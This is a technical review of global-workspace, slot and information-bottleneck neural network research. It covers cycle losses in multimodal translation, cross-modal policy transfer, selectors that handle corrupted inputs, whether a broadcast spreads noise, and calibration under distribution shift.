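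Suppose a picture shows a small green triangle pointing left. In a full cycle, e_v maps the picture's vector x into the workspace, and d_t turns the result into a description vector, ideally one that means "small green triangle pointing left". Then e_t maps that description vector back into the workspace, and d_v turns the result into a picture vector. The squared error between this vector and x can be computed without anyone writing a description of the picture. If the description vector lost the triangle's direction, one coordinate might start at 0.8 and return as 0.2, which would add 0.36 to the error.

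A full cycle can also succeed when the translation is wrong. A network might describe every red shape as blue and every blue shape as red, then reverse the swap on the way back. Every picture would return unchanged and the loss would be zero. A few matched pairs are enough to rule this out, so Devillers and colleagues kept some supervision.

The losses also reinforce one another. If a picture x and its description y have the same workspace vector, and each decoder undoes its own encoder, then d_t(e_v(x)) = d_t(e_t(y)) = y, so the picture is correctly translated into text. Unpaired data can therefore improve translation indirectly.

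### How much paired data the cycle losses save

To measure how much cycle losses reduce the need for matched pairs, Devillers and colleagues hid most of the matches in their data and varied how many remained. On Simple Shapes with attribute lists, a network trained using cycle losses with 5,000 matched pairs translated about as well as one trained without those losses with 30,000. They repeated the test on Factory, a set of rendered workshop scenes in which only a table changes.

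| Dataset | Description | Reduction in pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Shapes | Attribute list | about 6 times |
| Simple Shapes | English sentence | 4.5 times |
| Factory | Attribute list | about 7 times |
| Factory | English sentence | 4.3 times |

The networks with cycle losses also learned from unpaired examples, which the other networks could not use. About 50,000 unpaired examples gave most of the benefit on Simple Shapes, and about 10,000 gave most of it on Factory.

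The exact factors are uncertain because each comes from a single training run. The sevenfold saving is for 200 pairs, where the advantage was largest. Tuning also favoured the larger combinations of losses. On Simple Shapes, the researchers chose the weight of each added loss from three values, so they could try 27 settings for the network with all four losses but only one for the network with translation alone. This difference is unlikely to explain a sixfold saving, but it may have increased it.

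This reduction doesn't require a shared space. Networks trained with only the translation and full-cycle losses also needed far fewer pairs, and the 4.3-fold figure comes from one of them. Those two losses don't make the vision and text encoders use the workspace in the same way.

### Moving a policy from one modality to another

A stricter test is whether behaviour learned through one modality works through another. In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) froze a trained workspace, then trained a policy by trial and error to choose an action for each observation. The policy received workspace vectors from one modality during training and from the other during testing, with no retraining. In Simple Shapes, it had to move a shape to the centre and point it upwards. In Factory, a simulated robot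 had to find and reach a table, using either camera images or a list of positions and angles.

The researchers ran each task with all the pairs and with only some of them (1% for Simple Shapes and 25% for Factory), and trained each policy five times. When the workspace was trained with all four losses, the policy performed almost as well in the new modality as in the old one in all four settings. AVAE, an earlier method that aligns two autoencoders, transferred well only in Simple Shapes with all the pairs. A workspace trained without cycle losses and a version trained only with the contrastive loss, as CLIP is, did not transfer well in any setting. The paper plots these returns but gives no exact figures.

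The cycle losses seem to do more than reduce the need for matched data. Surprisingly, the version without them failed when the modality changed even if every picture had a matching description, though it did as well as the full workspace when the modality stayed the same. A likely reason for the failure is that the contrastive loss compares only directions. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1, but they give a policy different inputs. The demi-cycle loss pushes the encodings toward an exact match, because d_t has to recover the same description from both e_v(x) and e_t(y).

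The comparison omits a simple baseline in which a separate network translates pictures into attributes and passes them to a policy trained on attribute lists, with no common format in between. If that worked as well, the transfer would depend on good translation rather than on a shared space.

### Planning in the workspace and losing a modality

Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025), in *Multimodal Dreaming*, added a world model to the Simple Shapes agent. In this version, pictures and attributes can enter the workspace together:

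z = tanh( α_v e_v(x) + α_a e_a(y) ), with α_v + α_a = 1

where y is now the vector of the attribute list and e_a its encoder. The world model predicts the next workspace vector and the reward for each action, and the policy practises on these predictions. The table shows how many steps in the real environment each agent needed to reach 75% of the best return. PPO is a standard trial-and-error method without a world model, and Dreamer is a standard method with one.

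| Agent | What it receives | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Pictures only | just under 1,000,000 |
| VAE-PPO | Separate picture and attribute vectors | 400,000 |
| GW-PPO | Workspace vector | 200,000 |
| Dreamer | Pictures and attributes | about 200,000 |
| VAE-Dreamer | Separate picture and attribute vectors | about 200,000 |
| GW-Dreamer | Workspace vector | 20,000 |

VAE-Dreamer is the best control because it uses the same frozen autoencoders as GW-Dreamer but has no workspace. It needed ten times as many steps as GW-Dreamer. However, the step counts leave out the data used to pretrain the workspace, which included matched pairs. GW-Dreamer's final return was also slightly below Dreamer's, and the experiments used only one simple environment.

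The researchers then removed either the pictures or the attributes from the trained agents' inputs. The performance of VAE-PPO, Dreamer and VAE-Dreamer collapsed, while both workspace agents stayed close to their original performance and above the 75% threshold.

This is good evidence that a workspace agent can work with one modality, but the comparison favoured it. The researchers set the missing modality's weight to 0 and the other's to 1 by hand, so the agent didn't have to detect the failure. The workspace had also been trained on single modalities, because its translation and cycle losses use those same weights, while the other agents had always received every input they were built for. A VAE-Dreamer trained with randomly missing inputs would have been a fairer baseline. *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (Bertin-Johannet, Scipio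 and colleagues, 2026) has since added a selector that learns to set the weights.

Equal weights cause a different problem when the inputs disagree. If the picture and the attribute list give different colours and sizes, the workspace vector decodes to an object with a colour and size halfway between the two. Every module that reads the workspace then receives the same content, but that content matches neither input.

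### Whether the benefit comes from the space or the losses

In their ablations, Devillers and colleagues compare networks "with" and "without" a workspace, but the networks all have the same architecture and differ only in their losses. The researchers describe the workspace as implicit, meaning that it emerges from the training objectives. The ablations can therefore show which losses matter, but not whether the architecture matters.

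In one of their tests, a classifier learned from pictures to pick the odd one out of three shapes, then had to do the same from descriptions. Only the networks trained with the contrastive loss generalised properly. The others lost much of their accuracy but stayed above the one-in-three chance level. Another test measured how well the workspace preserved the type of shape, using networks trained on all 500,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

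| Losses | Simple classifier on picture vectors | Matching pictures to descriptions of each shape |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| Contrastive and translation | 99.0 | 97.5 |
| All four | 99.9 | 98.6 |

The contrastive loss alone aligns the modalities but lets the encoders discard details. Adding translation forces them to keep the details needed to produce the other modality, which accounts for most of the improvement here. In a test with real photographs and captions, a classifier on the picture vectors reached 55.7% on ImageNet with all four losses and 50.3% with the contrastive loss alone. That comparison adds three losses at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

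None of these comparisons varies the size of the workspace, so they provide no evidence that a narrow one is better. With many modalities, a shared space needs fewer networks than direct translation. Translating directly between every pair of n modalities takes n(n − 1) networks, while a workspace takes 2n encoders and decoders. Ten modalities would need 90 networks for direct translation and 20 for a workspace, but two would need 2 and 4, so experiments with two modalities can't show this advantage. A shared space might also connect modalities that never occur together in the data, as VanRullen and Kanai hoped, but testing that requires at least three modalities.

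### Why cycle consistency doesn't guarantee consistent answers

Cycle consistency is a training loss that measures how much a vector changes when it is translated into another modality and back. In the rest of this report, consistency means that a model gives the same answer when someone rephrases a question or presents it as a picture. The network that swaps red and blue has perfect cycle consistency, but it could answer "red" from a picture and "blue" from the matching description.

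A shared workspace would guarantee consistent answers if a picture and its description produced exactly the same workspace vector and the answer depended only on that vector. Trained encoders make the two vectors only approximately equal, and a slight difference can change a close decision. Descriptions also omit details such as exact size. "Small" covers a range of sizes, so one sentence can match several different pictures.

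There appear to be no published tests of whether workspace, slot or modular networks give the same answer when a question is rephrased or asked in another modality. The policy-transfer experiments come closest, but they compare average returns, which could be the same even if a policy chose different actions from pictures than from attributes in the same situation. The question-answering studies of slots by Singh and colleagues and by Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues mainly measure accuracy.

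In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 ordinary multimodal models the same questions as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only questions whose text the model could transcribe perfectly. The share of these questions that a model answered the same way in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Most models did best with plain text.

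These scores depend heavily on accuracy. On a set of newly generated equations, GPT-5-mini was right 98.7% of the time with text, 95.3% with the mixture and 97.3% with images. If its mistakes in the three forms were unrelated, it would get all three right 91.5% of the time, which is close to its measured agreement of 91.9%. Testing whether an architecture improves consistency therefore requires comparing models of equal accuracy.

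Among the open models, those whose internal vectors for a picture and its matching word were more similar also gave more consistent answers. This fits the argument for aligning modalities, but van Sprang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity causes the consistency. More capable models may have both.

Passing every modality through the same layers isn't enough to make a model consistent. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) studied three models that process sound, images and text in one language network. From each model's internal state at the point where it chose its answer, it was possible to tell almost perfectly whether the question had come as sound or as an image. The contrastive loss in a workspace works against this separation, which shared layers alone can leave in place.

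Cho and Park also identified three directions in the internal state that encode the chosen answer. When they shifted the state along these directions for only one modality, answers that had agreed no longer matched. Making the same shift in both modalities mostly preserved agreement. Two other directions predicted whether the answers would disagree, but shifting the state along them had no more effect than a random shift. A direction that predicts disagreement may therefore be useless for correcting it. The researchers caused the disagreement artificially, so the experiment doesn't establish that natural disagreements arise in the same way.

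Researchers use a consensus score to measure how consistently a model answers rephrased questions. *Contrast and Classify* (2020) defines it as the share of groups of k phrasings of a question in which every answer is at least partly right. A model that answers three of four phrasings correctly scores 75% for k = 1, 50% for k = 2, 25% for k = 3 and 0% for k = 4. Pythia, which won a 2018 competition in answering questions about images, scored only 39.49% for k = 4 in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019).

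That paper also connects the two meanings of consistency. Its training method has a model answer a question, generate a new question from the answer, and answer the new question. Adding this cycle to an existing model, BAN, raised its consensus score for every k. BAN has no shared workspace, and the cycle worked on questions and answers, which are what the test measures.

*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) directly rewards a model for consistent answers across different views of the same geometry problem. The comparison kept the model and training data the same and changed only how the method grouped and rewarded answers. Accuracy improved on general benchmarks and on tests for hallucination, meaning answers that the image doesn't support. An ordinary model trained with such a reward is therefore the baseline a workspace would have to beat.

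## Does a workspace filter noise or spread it?

A shared workspace gives every module the same content, which helps the modules agree but also spreads any error in the workspace to all of them. The results of two recent studies seem to conflict on which effect is stronger. The Toulouse group gave its workspace a small selector and found that the system handled corrupted inputs better. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) added noise to the workspaces of small gridworld agents and found that noise at about 4% of the signal was enough to spoil their decisions.

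### A selector on top of a frozen workspace

When the Toulouse agents kept working without one of their modalities, the researchers had set the weights of the inputs by hand. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained a selector to set them instead. To find out how much the selector could do alone, they trained the system in three stages and froze each part before moving on:

1. They trained the workspace on clean data, with the group's usual translation, contrastive and cycle losses and with random weights on the inputs.
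2. They trained small classifiers to read properties such as shape or colour from the workspace vector, again on clean data.
3. They corrupted all but one of the inputs and trained only the selector, using the classifiers' loss.

The workspace and the classifiers never saw corrupted data, so any gain over random weights has to come from the selector.

Let gᵢ be the workspace vector that input i produces by itself, and n the number of inputs. The selector computes

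z₀ = tanh( (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ )

sᵢ = (K gᵢ) · (Q z₀)

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

z = tanh( Σᵢ αᵢ gᵢ )

It first mixes the inputs equally to get z₀. It then compares each input with z₀, using two learned linear maps K and Q. A softmax turns the scores into the weights for the final workspace vector z.

For example, suppose workspace vectors have two numbers, and a clean picture gives (0.5, 0.5) while two corrupted inputs give (3, 0) and (0, −3). Suppose also that K leaves a vector unchanged and Q reverses its sign, so that an input scores low if it resembles the mixture. The equal mixture is (0.82, −0.68) after the tanh. The scores are −0.07, −2.47 and −2.05, and the weights are 0.81, 0.07 and 0.11. The final vector is (0.56, 0.07), which is much closer than the equal mixture to (0.46, 0.46), the result from the clean input alone. The selector works here because heavy noise makes the corrupted vectors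 large, so the mixture resembles them and they score low. The trained maps may use other signs of corruption, but they can't rely on most inputs being clean, because two of the three are corrupted.

### How well the selector transferred

The main tests used Simple Shapes, which has three inputs (pictures, attribute lists and text), and MM-IMDb, where a system predicts a film's genres from its poster and synopsis. For Simple Shapes, the researchers added random noise to the vectors entering the workspace, up to a level that reduced performance to chance. For MM-IMDb, they applied up to four realistic corruptions to the poster or the synopsis, which reduced performance by only about 7% at most.

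They compared the selector with two established ways of combining inputs. GMU learns a separate gate for each feature. DynMM chooses among several ways of combining the inputs, including using only one input. Both were trained end to end on the corrupted data.

| System | Parameters trained on corrupted shapes | Parameters trained on corrupted films |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace with selector | 4,544 | 0.06 million |
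| DynMM | 92,578 | 4.48 million |
| GMU | 113,340 | 5.01 million |

The saving comes from having less to retrain. Including the frozen parts, the three systems in the shapes test each have roughly three million parameters.

All three did poorly when the amount of corruption at test time differed from the amount in training. The selector performed well at the levels it had trained on, and at most other levels it still did better than the other two. After training at maximum corruption, it tended to give more corrupted inputs less weight, with a correlation between corruption and weight of −0.64 on the shapes and −0.29 on the films.

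Transfer to new tasks worked better. The researchers trained the selector on one of the five shape properties, under heavy noise, and tested it on the other four. It beat random weights by as much on the new tasks as on the original one, and did the same across four groups of film genres. The competing methods transferred poorly, even with new classifiers trained on their outputs. A selector that detects whether an input is reliable can be reused for any question about that input. The test favoured the selector in one respect, though, because every task required the same behaviour, relying on the clean input.

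In a harder test, one of the three inputs was always noisy while the selector was being trained. The selector could have learned to ignore that input, and would then fail badly if it later became the only clean one. When the researchers made it the only clean input, accuracy fell by less than 5%. GMU and DynMM did much worse, even though their classifiers had been retrained for the new conditions. The selector probably coped better because it applies the same map K to every input, and the workspace has already put all the inputs into a common format. This is some of the best evidence that a common format helps with robustness. However, the workspace had already learned from clean examples of all three inputs, so a clean version of that input was not new to it.

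The selector also helped on uncorrupted films. The table gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each genre and averages the results over the genres. CLIP and BLIP-2 are the pretrained networks that supplied the inputs.

| Inputs from | Random weights | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.00 | 53.48 |
| BLIP-2 | 60.41 | 65.34 |

The gain of 4.9 points with BLIP-2 is large compared with the reported spreads of 0.52 and 0.14. However, the selector trained together with the workspace in this test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the selector's effect as well as the corruption tests do. The score of 65.34 is also higher than the 62.00 and 63.30 of two strong competing models, but the workspace had trained with the genre labels as a third modality, and the competing models did not use labels that way. The comparison between random and learned weights is fairer because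 both versions had the labels.

Every corruption test left at least one input clean. If all the inputs were corrupted, the selector would still have to let at least one through, because its weights always add up to one. A selector with an empty option, like the one in the 2019 modular network, could assign its weight to that option instead.

### Noise in the slots themselves

Phua disturbed the workspace after the modules had written to it. The agents moved through a small grid and had to remember two cues, a colour and a type of object. After a delay they reported one and then the other, choosing among seven actions. They learned by imitating a program that always gave the right action.

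The workspace agent has four slots, each holding 16 numbers. At each write, a recurrent network outputs a vector, which goes into the first empty slot or, if all are full, overwrites one fixed slot. Nothing competes for access to the slots. A small network then computes the action from all 64 numbers. The cues reach the agent only through the workspace, so agents without one could do little better than guess. When Phua disabled two of the four slots after training, the share of episodes with both reports correct fell from 99.5% to 28.1%, and with no slots it fell to zero.

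A second agent adds a self-model, which takes in a summary of the workspace, the recurrent state, the scores of the possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. It compresses these 89 numbers into a vector that varies in only about two independent ways. Phua trained the self-model to predict whether the agent's next report would be correct, mainly for a separate experiment on confidence. In the standard version, the agent also uses this vector to choose its actions. In a control version, the self-model is off and the agent chooses its actions directly from the workspace.

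The test added random noise to every slot between the write and the read. The signal in the slots had a standard deviation of 1, so noise of 0.04 is 4% of the signal.

| Agent | Noise at which accuracy falls to 75% |
|---|---|
| Workspace only | about 0.04 |
| Workspace only, trained with dropout and weight decay | 0.033 |
| Workspace only, trained with noise in the slots | 0.035 |
| Workspace with a plain 64-number layer before the action | 0.023 |
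| Workspace with self-model | above 0.50 |
| Workspace with self-model, actions bypass it | above 0.50 |

The workspace-only agent's accuracy fell from 100% to 75% at noise of 0.04 and was near chance at 0.10. Two standard ways of making networks less brittle, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (penalising large weights), did not help, and neither did training with noisy slots. The self-model agent still got more than 80% of its reports right at noise of 0.50.

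### What made one agent fragile and the other robust

Phua's explanation is that a broadcast amplifies noise along with the signal. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because just one module in the workspace-only agent reads the slots, the network that chooses the action. The experiment also doesn't vary the number of readers or compare the workspace with private channels that carry the same noise.

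The noise can't have destroyed the information either, unless the agent stored its cues in almost identical form. If the vectors for two cues differ by 1 in each of a slot's 16 numbers, they are √16 = 4 apart, and an ideal reader confuses them only when the noise moves one more than 2 units towards the other. At noise of 0.50, that is four standard deviations, which happens about once in 30,000 reads. At 0.04 it is 50 standard deviations, so a reader that fails at that level is using the slots badly.

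One possible cause is a very steep read-out. Phua measured how strongly a small change in the slots affected what came after them in the workspace agents from the capacity test, and found median values between about 78 and 175. If these values describe the action scores, noise of 0.04 in the most sensitive direction would shift a score by roughly 3 to 7. A shift of 3 is enough to lower the probability of the right action from 0.95 to just under 0.5. Weight decay and training with noise usually make a read-out less steep, so it is surprising that they made no difference here, and the cause is still unknown.

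It is also hard to tell how the self-model affects robustness. The agent stays robust when its actions bypass the self-model, so the self-model isn't removing the noise when the agent acts. Training the self-model probably changed how the agent stores cues in the slots or reads them. Phua therefore treats the robustness as a property of this family of agents, not of compression alone.

The plain layer was meant to test whether any bottleneck would work as well, but its 64 numbers match the total from four slots of 16, so it doesn't narrow the channel. The agents with this layer were also trained only to imitate, not to predict their own mistakes. Training a workspace-only agent to do both, without a self-model, would show whether the added training goal is enough on its own.

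The evidence from this control is also limited, because it comes from a pilot with five training runs, while the main comparisons used 20. Two of the five self-model agents in the pilot fell to 75% accuracy at noise of about 0.17, well below the headline figure. That is still about four times the noise the workspace-only agent tolerated, so the advantage looks real, but its size is uncertain.

A network that tolerates internal noise may not tolerate distribution shift. Phua found that agents whose slots shared more content tended to lose more accuracy on unfamiliar episodes, with a correlation of 0.39. This is weak evidence against workspaces, because the analysis counts agents with no working workspace as sharing nothing, and any that were already guessing had little accuracy to lose.

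### Sixteen readers of one broadcast

A broadcast does create a risk that Phua's single reader couldn't reveal. Suppose a network averages 16 modules' estimates of the same quantity, and each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average's error has a standard deviation of 1/√16 = 0.25. If all 16 modules read the quantity from one slot and the error is in the slot, they all make the same error. The standard deviation then stays at 1, the same as with one module.

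In between, the error of the average is

σ √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

where σ is the error of one module, n is the number of modules and ρ is the correlation between any two modules' errors. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.25 and 16 modules, the result is 0.54. More modules can never bring it below 0.5, because the shared part of the error doesn't average out.

Shared errors are also harder to notice. If each of 16 modules is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least half of them are wrong together less than once in 10,000 cases. If they all rely on the same message and it is wrong 10% of the time, they are all wrong together 10% of the time and agree perfectly. Similarly, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that working together helps language-model agents filter out independent deviations, but that repeated reuse of shared context can amplify an error until the agents reach a false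 consensus.

By the same arithmetic, the workspace does better when the noise enters before the write. If 16 modules write independently noisy versions of the same content and the workspace averages them, the error falls from 1 to 0.25 before the broadcast, and every reader benefits. The workspace still passes on in full any noise that enters after the write.

Averaging inputs equally works poorly when some are much noisier than others. With one clean input and two whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, equal weights leave an error with a standard deviation of 2.36. A selector that assigns weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 can reduce it to 0.35.

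### One wrong message and three wrong answers

He and Wu demonstrate a shared error in trained networks. In one of their language models, a source module has information about who holds each object, and three receivers have information about each person's location, colour and access. The researchers again replaced one of the source's messages with one from another input. In two trained models, all three receivers gave answers that matched the wrong message in 448 and 412 of 512 episodes, compared with 20 and 12 without the swap. With the original message, the models had answered all three questions correctly in 458 and 416 episodes, so the wrong message changed all three answers almost as often as the models had originally got all three right. By contrast, when the researchers changed what a single receiver looked up, the other two gave the same answers as before.

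The damage depended largely on the message's weight. In smaller tests with one receiver, the swap had 46% to 60% of its full effect when the selector gave the source a weight of 0.3, but only 1% to 3% at 0.01. A selector that detected a bad message and gave it a very low weight could therefore prevent nearly all the harm.

The selector in these models didn't do this. It gave the source a weight above 0.95 on average, and the weights barely changed from one input to another. Training contained no corrupted messages, so the selector learned which module to favor but not when to reduce that module's weight. Competition for access therefore doesn't protect a model by itself. Fixed equal weights were slightly safer, with 90% of swaps taking effect in the main models instead of 97%, and accuracy was about the same.

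He and Wu also tried random noise of the same size as the swap, in two models with a second route between the modules. The noise produced the swapped-in answer in only 3 and 2 of 512 cases, compared with 76 and 134 for the real message. These counts are weak evidence of robustness, because they leave out any other wrong answers the noise might have caused. A model can also tolerate noise just by ignoring the broadcast. In their model where one module did the whole task, noise in the broadcast changed none of 2,048 outputs for this reason. Phua's agents couldn't have been robust in this way, because their cues had no other route.

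### Where the noise enters

Most of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are sorted by where the disturbance enters and whether a selector can still respond to it.

| Experiment | Disturbance | Can a selector respond? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertin-Johannet and colleagues | In the inputs, before the write | Yes, after training on corrupted inputs | The selector shifts weight to the clean input |
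| He and Wu, three receivers | In a message, after the selector has scored it | No | All three receivers usually follow the wrong message |
| Phua, workspace only | In the slots, after the write | No, there is none | Accuracy falls to 75% at noise of 0.04 |
| Phua, with self-model | In the slots, after the write | No, there is none | Accuracy stays above 80% at noise of 0.50 |

The last row doesn't fit the rule that noise after the write is always harmful. A network can also be made more robust to noise by storing its content in well-separated vectors and using a less sensitive readout. A selector protects only against noise that arrives before it selects.

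*Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access* (2026) proves that, for a workspace with one slot, no differentiable selection rule can both always admit only the highest-scoring module and satisfy the paper's condition for robustness. For example, if two modules score 1.00 and 0.99, a strict rule admits only the first, and raising the second score by 0.02 replaces the entire contents of the workspace. With a softmax, the same change would only move the first module's weight from 0.502 to 0.498, but some of the lower-scoring module's message would always get in, including any noise in it.

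Teams of language-model agents are a rough parallel to a shared workspace, on a larger scale. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, but 4.4-fold when a central agent checked first. The separate agents exchanged no messages, so the difference reflects the benefit of checking rather than any harm from sharing.

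A centre can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports 29,000 test runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks because evidence could travel by another path, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. These agents exchange text rather than vectors, but the results fit the same account. Checking content before combining it removes some bad contributions, but if the only channel is faulty, readers have no other source.

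### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could run a first test without new training by adding noise to the final workspace vector, instead of the inputs, in the trained system of Bertin-Johannet and colleagues. The selector would already have set its weights, so it could not adjust them to the noise. If accuracy collapsed at a noise level that the selector handles well in the inputs, the point where noise enters would explain most of the difference between the two studies. If accuracy held, the classifiers or the workspace format would explain more of the system's robustness.

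A fuller experiment could start from the three-receiver model of He and Wu, where the right answer for each receiver is known. It would need several source modules that know the same facts, so that the selector has a choice. The experimenters would then vary four things:

- whether noise enters the messages before the selector scores them or the workspace after the write
- whether the selector has trained on corrupted messages or uses fixed equal weights
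- whether all the receivers get the same random noise or each gets its own, at the same strength
- whether the network also trains to predict its own mistakes, without a self-model

The third comparison isolates the effect of the broadcast. Each receiver faces equally strong noise in both conditions, so its accuracy should stay the same. However, all three receivers should fail together in a larger share of episodes when the noise is shared. If individual accuracy also fell, the broadcast would be causing more harm than shared noise can explain.

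Experimenters would need to compare networks that are equally accurate without noise, and measure the noise relative to the distance between messages that require different answers. Otherwise a network could look robust only because its messages are larger. They should also test noise levels absent from training, where every system in the selector study performed poorly.

If the account above is right, the trained selector will help against noise in the messages but do almost nothing against noise in the workspace. If training the network to predict its own mistakes protects it from noise in the workspace, Phua's result would come from that training goal and not from the self-model's structure. If fixed equal weights do as well as the trained selector even when only some messages are noisy, the argument that the workspace filters noise would fail.

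## Do bottlenecks improve calibration?

Most experiments on workspaces, slots and discrete messages measured accuracy but not confidence. The main exception is the variational information bottleneck, a classifier trained to predict from a noisy code, with a penalty on the information the code retains. The noise gives a specific reason to expect better calibration, and some studies have found an improvement. None of them compared the bottleneck with an ordinary network whose temperature had been fitted, so that one-parameter adjustment might have improved calibration as much.

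### Why a noisy code lowers confidence

In place of the ideal objective, I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X), training maximises the average of

log q(y|z) − β log( e(z|x) / m(z) )

over the training examples and over random draws of the code. Here e(z|x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for input x, q(y|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct label y when it receives code z, and m(z) is the shared reference distribution. The first term is ordinary classifier training, except that the decoder has to cope with codes that noise has displaced. The second term, averaged over the draws, is the rate, which grows when the encoder packs an input's codes tightly together. For an ambiguous picture, where a more precise code would hardly improve the prediction, wide noise is the cheaper choice.

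At test time, the network draws a few dozen codes for each input and averages the decoder's probabilities. Suppose each code is a single number z, and the decoder gives "coat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4z)). For a picture whose codes centre on 0.5, using only the centre would give a probability of 0.88. If noise spreads the codes to −0.7, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.7, the probabilities are 0.06, 0.60, 0.97 and 1.00, which average 0.66. For a picture centred on 3, the same noise leaves the confidence above 0.99. Dividing 4z by a temperature of 3 would also lower the first picture's confidence to 0.66, but it would lower the second's to 0.98. Noise can thus reduce confidence near a class boundary while barely changing it in clear cases.

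Alemi and colleagues compare this averaging to an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose averaged predictions tend to be well calibrated. The comparison is only partly right. Separately trained networks learn different features, so they can classify an unfamiliar picture differently, whereas all the draws from a noisy code come from one encoder. If that encoder places a strange object deep inside the region for handbags, with little noise, every draw will be classified as a handbag.

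### The clothing experiment

In the 2018 test on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the bottleneck network was right 92.8% of the time and the ordinary network 92.9%. Alemi and colleagues sorted the predictions into 20 bins and plotted accuracy against confidence. The ordinary network was overconfident, and the bottleneck network came closer to the line where confidence equals accuracy. Alemi and colleagues didn't report expected calibration error (ECE), and their plot doesn't include an ordinary network with a fitted temperature.

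The bottleneck network was no better at detecting its own mistakes, which Alemi and colleagues find unsurprising. If a network had a clear signal separating its right answers from its wrong ones, training could have used it to correct the wrong ones. The same argument applies to any architecture trained on the same labels, so there is little reason to expect networks with slots or workspaces to detect their mistakes much better on familiar data.

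For unfamiliar pictures, the results depend on the kind of picture. The table gives the AUROC for telling them from ordinary clothing pictures.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network at temperature 100, entropy | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
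| Clothing flipped left to right | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
| Clothing flipped upside down | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |

The rate beat the untreated ordinary network on all four. A high temperature did better than the rate on random noise and upside-down clothing. The rate clearly won on handwritten digits, but its lead on left-right flips was only 0.009, with no reported spread.

A temperature of 100 makes all the class probabilities nearly equal, and the small remaining differences in entropy depend almost entirely on how widely the logits are spread. The ordinary network's logits are evidently less spread out for strange pictures. This difference can be used to flag such pictures, but the normal softmax obscures it. Much of the bottleneck's apparent advantage was already available in the ordinary network.

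An ordinary clothing picture can also have a high rate. Using a version of the network with a two-number code, the researchers mixed 10,000 ordinary clothing pictures with 10,000 upside-down ones and looked at the ten with the highest rates. Only five were upside down. Two of the others each showed two pairs of trousers. Such pictures are rare in the dataset, but the network classified both correctly.

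### A bottleneck penalty under distribution shift

The most direct measurements of ECE under shift come from Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*. Invariant risk minimization is a training method that uses data from several environments, such as photographs and sketches, and looks for features that support the same prediction rule in all of them. One variant adds a bottleneck penalty. To the usual loss R_e in each environment e, it adds

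λ ( ∂R_e(w f) / ∂w at w = 1 )² + γ Var(f)

where f is what the network computes from an input, and λ and γ set the strength of the two penalties. The number w multiplies f, so it acts as the inverse of a temperature. The first penalty is zero when no small change of temperature would reduce the loss in that environment, which means that the method builds a form of temperature scaling into training. The second penalty is the bottleneck. It discourages f from varying much between inputs, as a practical substitute for charging for bits. This network adds no noise to its features, so any gain can't come from averaging over noisy codes.

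The first test used red and green digits, with digits below 5 in one class and the rest in the other. Green digits make up 10% and 20% of the first class in the two training environments, and 90% in the test environment. Increasing γ raised accuracy and lowered ECE in the test environment.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy and ECE can both improve when a network discards colour, whether or not it has learned anything about shape. If the second class has the reverse colours, a network that uses only colour is right about 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. With a constant confidence of 0.85, its ECE in the test is 0.75. A network that ignored the picture and gave each class a probability of 0.5 would have 50% test accuracy and an ECE of zero. Yoshida and Naganuma also selected the models for this dataset by their accuracy in the test environment,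 which a designer could not do in practice.

The other three datasets give better evidence. In one, the test digits are rotated by angles absent from training. In another, models train on three styles of picture and are tested on a fourth, art. In the last, they train on three collections of photographs and are tested on a fourth. The table gives ECE in percent on the unfamiliar environment, averaged over three runs.

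| Training method | Rotated digits | Picture styles | Photograph collections | Mean ECE | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.01 | 13.05 | 12.55 | 10.20 | 77.4 |
| Invariant, no bottleneck penalty | 5.74 | 12.97 | 22.79 | 13.83 | 78.1 |
| Invariant, with bottleneck penalty | 2.40 | 11.98 | 7.97 | 7.45 | 76.8 |

The last two rows are close to a matched comparison, since the methods differ in the bottleneck penalty. The penalty cut mean ECE almost in half, and about three quarters of that reduction came from the photograph collections. On picture styles, the improvement was smaller than the spread between runs, and another variant without a bottleneck reached 7.03. On rotated digits, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.4%.

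Two features of the design weaken the evidence. First, the researchers stopped training early to compare the methods at similar accuracy, and they used the test data to choose the stopping threshold that made the accuracies most alike. Stopping early can itself reduce overconfidence. Second, they did not test any version with a temperature fitted after training. They suggest that the penalty works by keeping the network simple and preventing overconfidence. If so, it may mostly lower confidence overall, and almost anything that lowers an overconfident network's confidence improves its calibration on shifted data.

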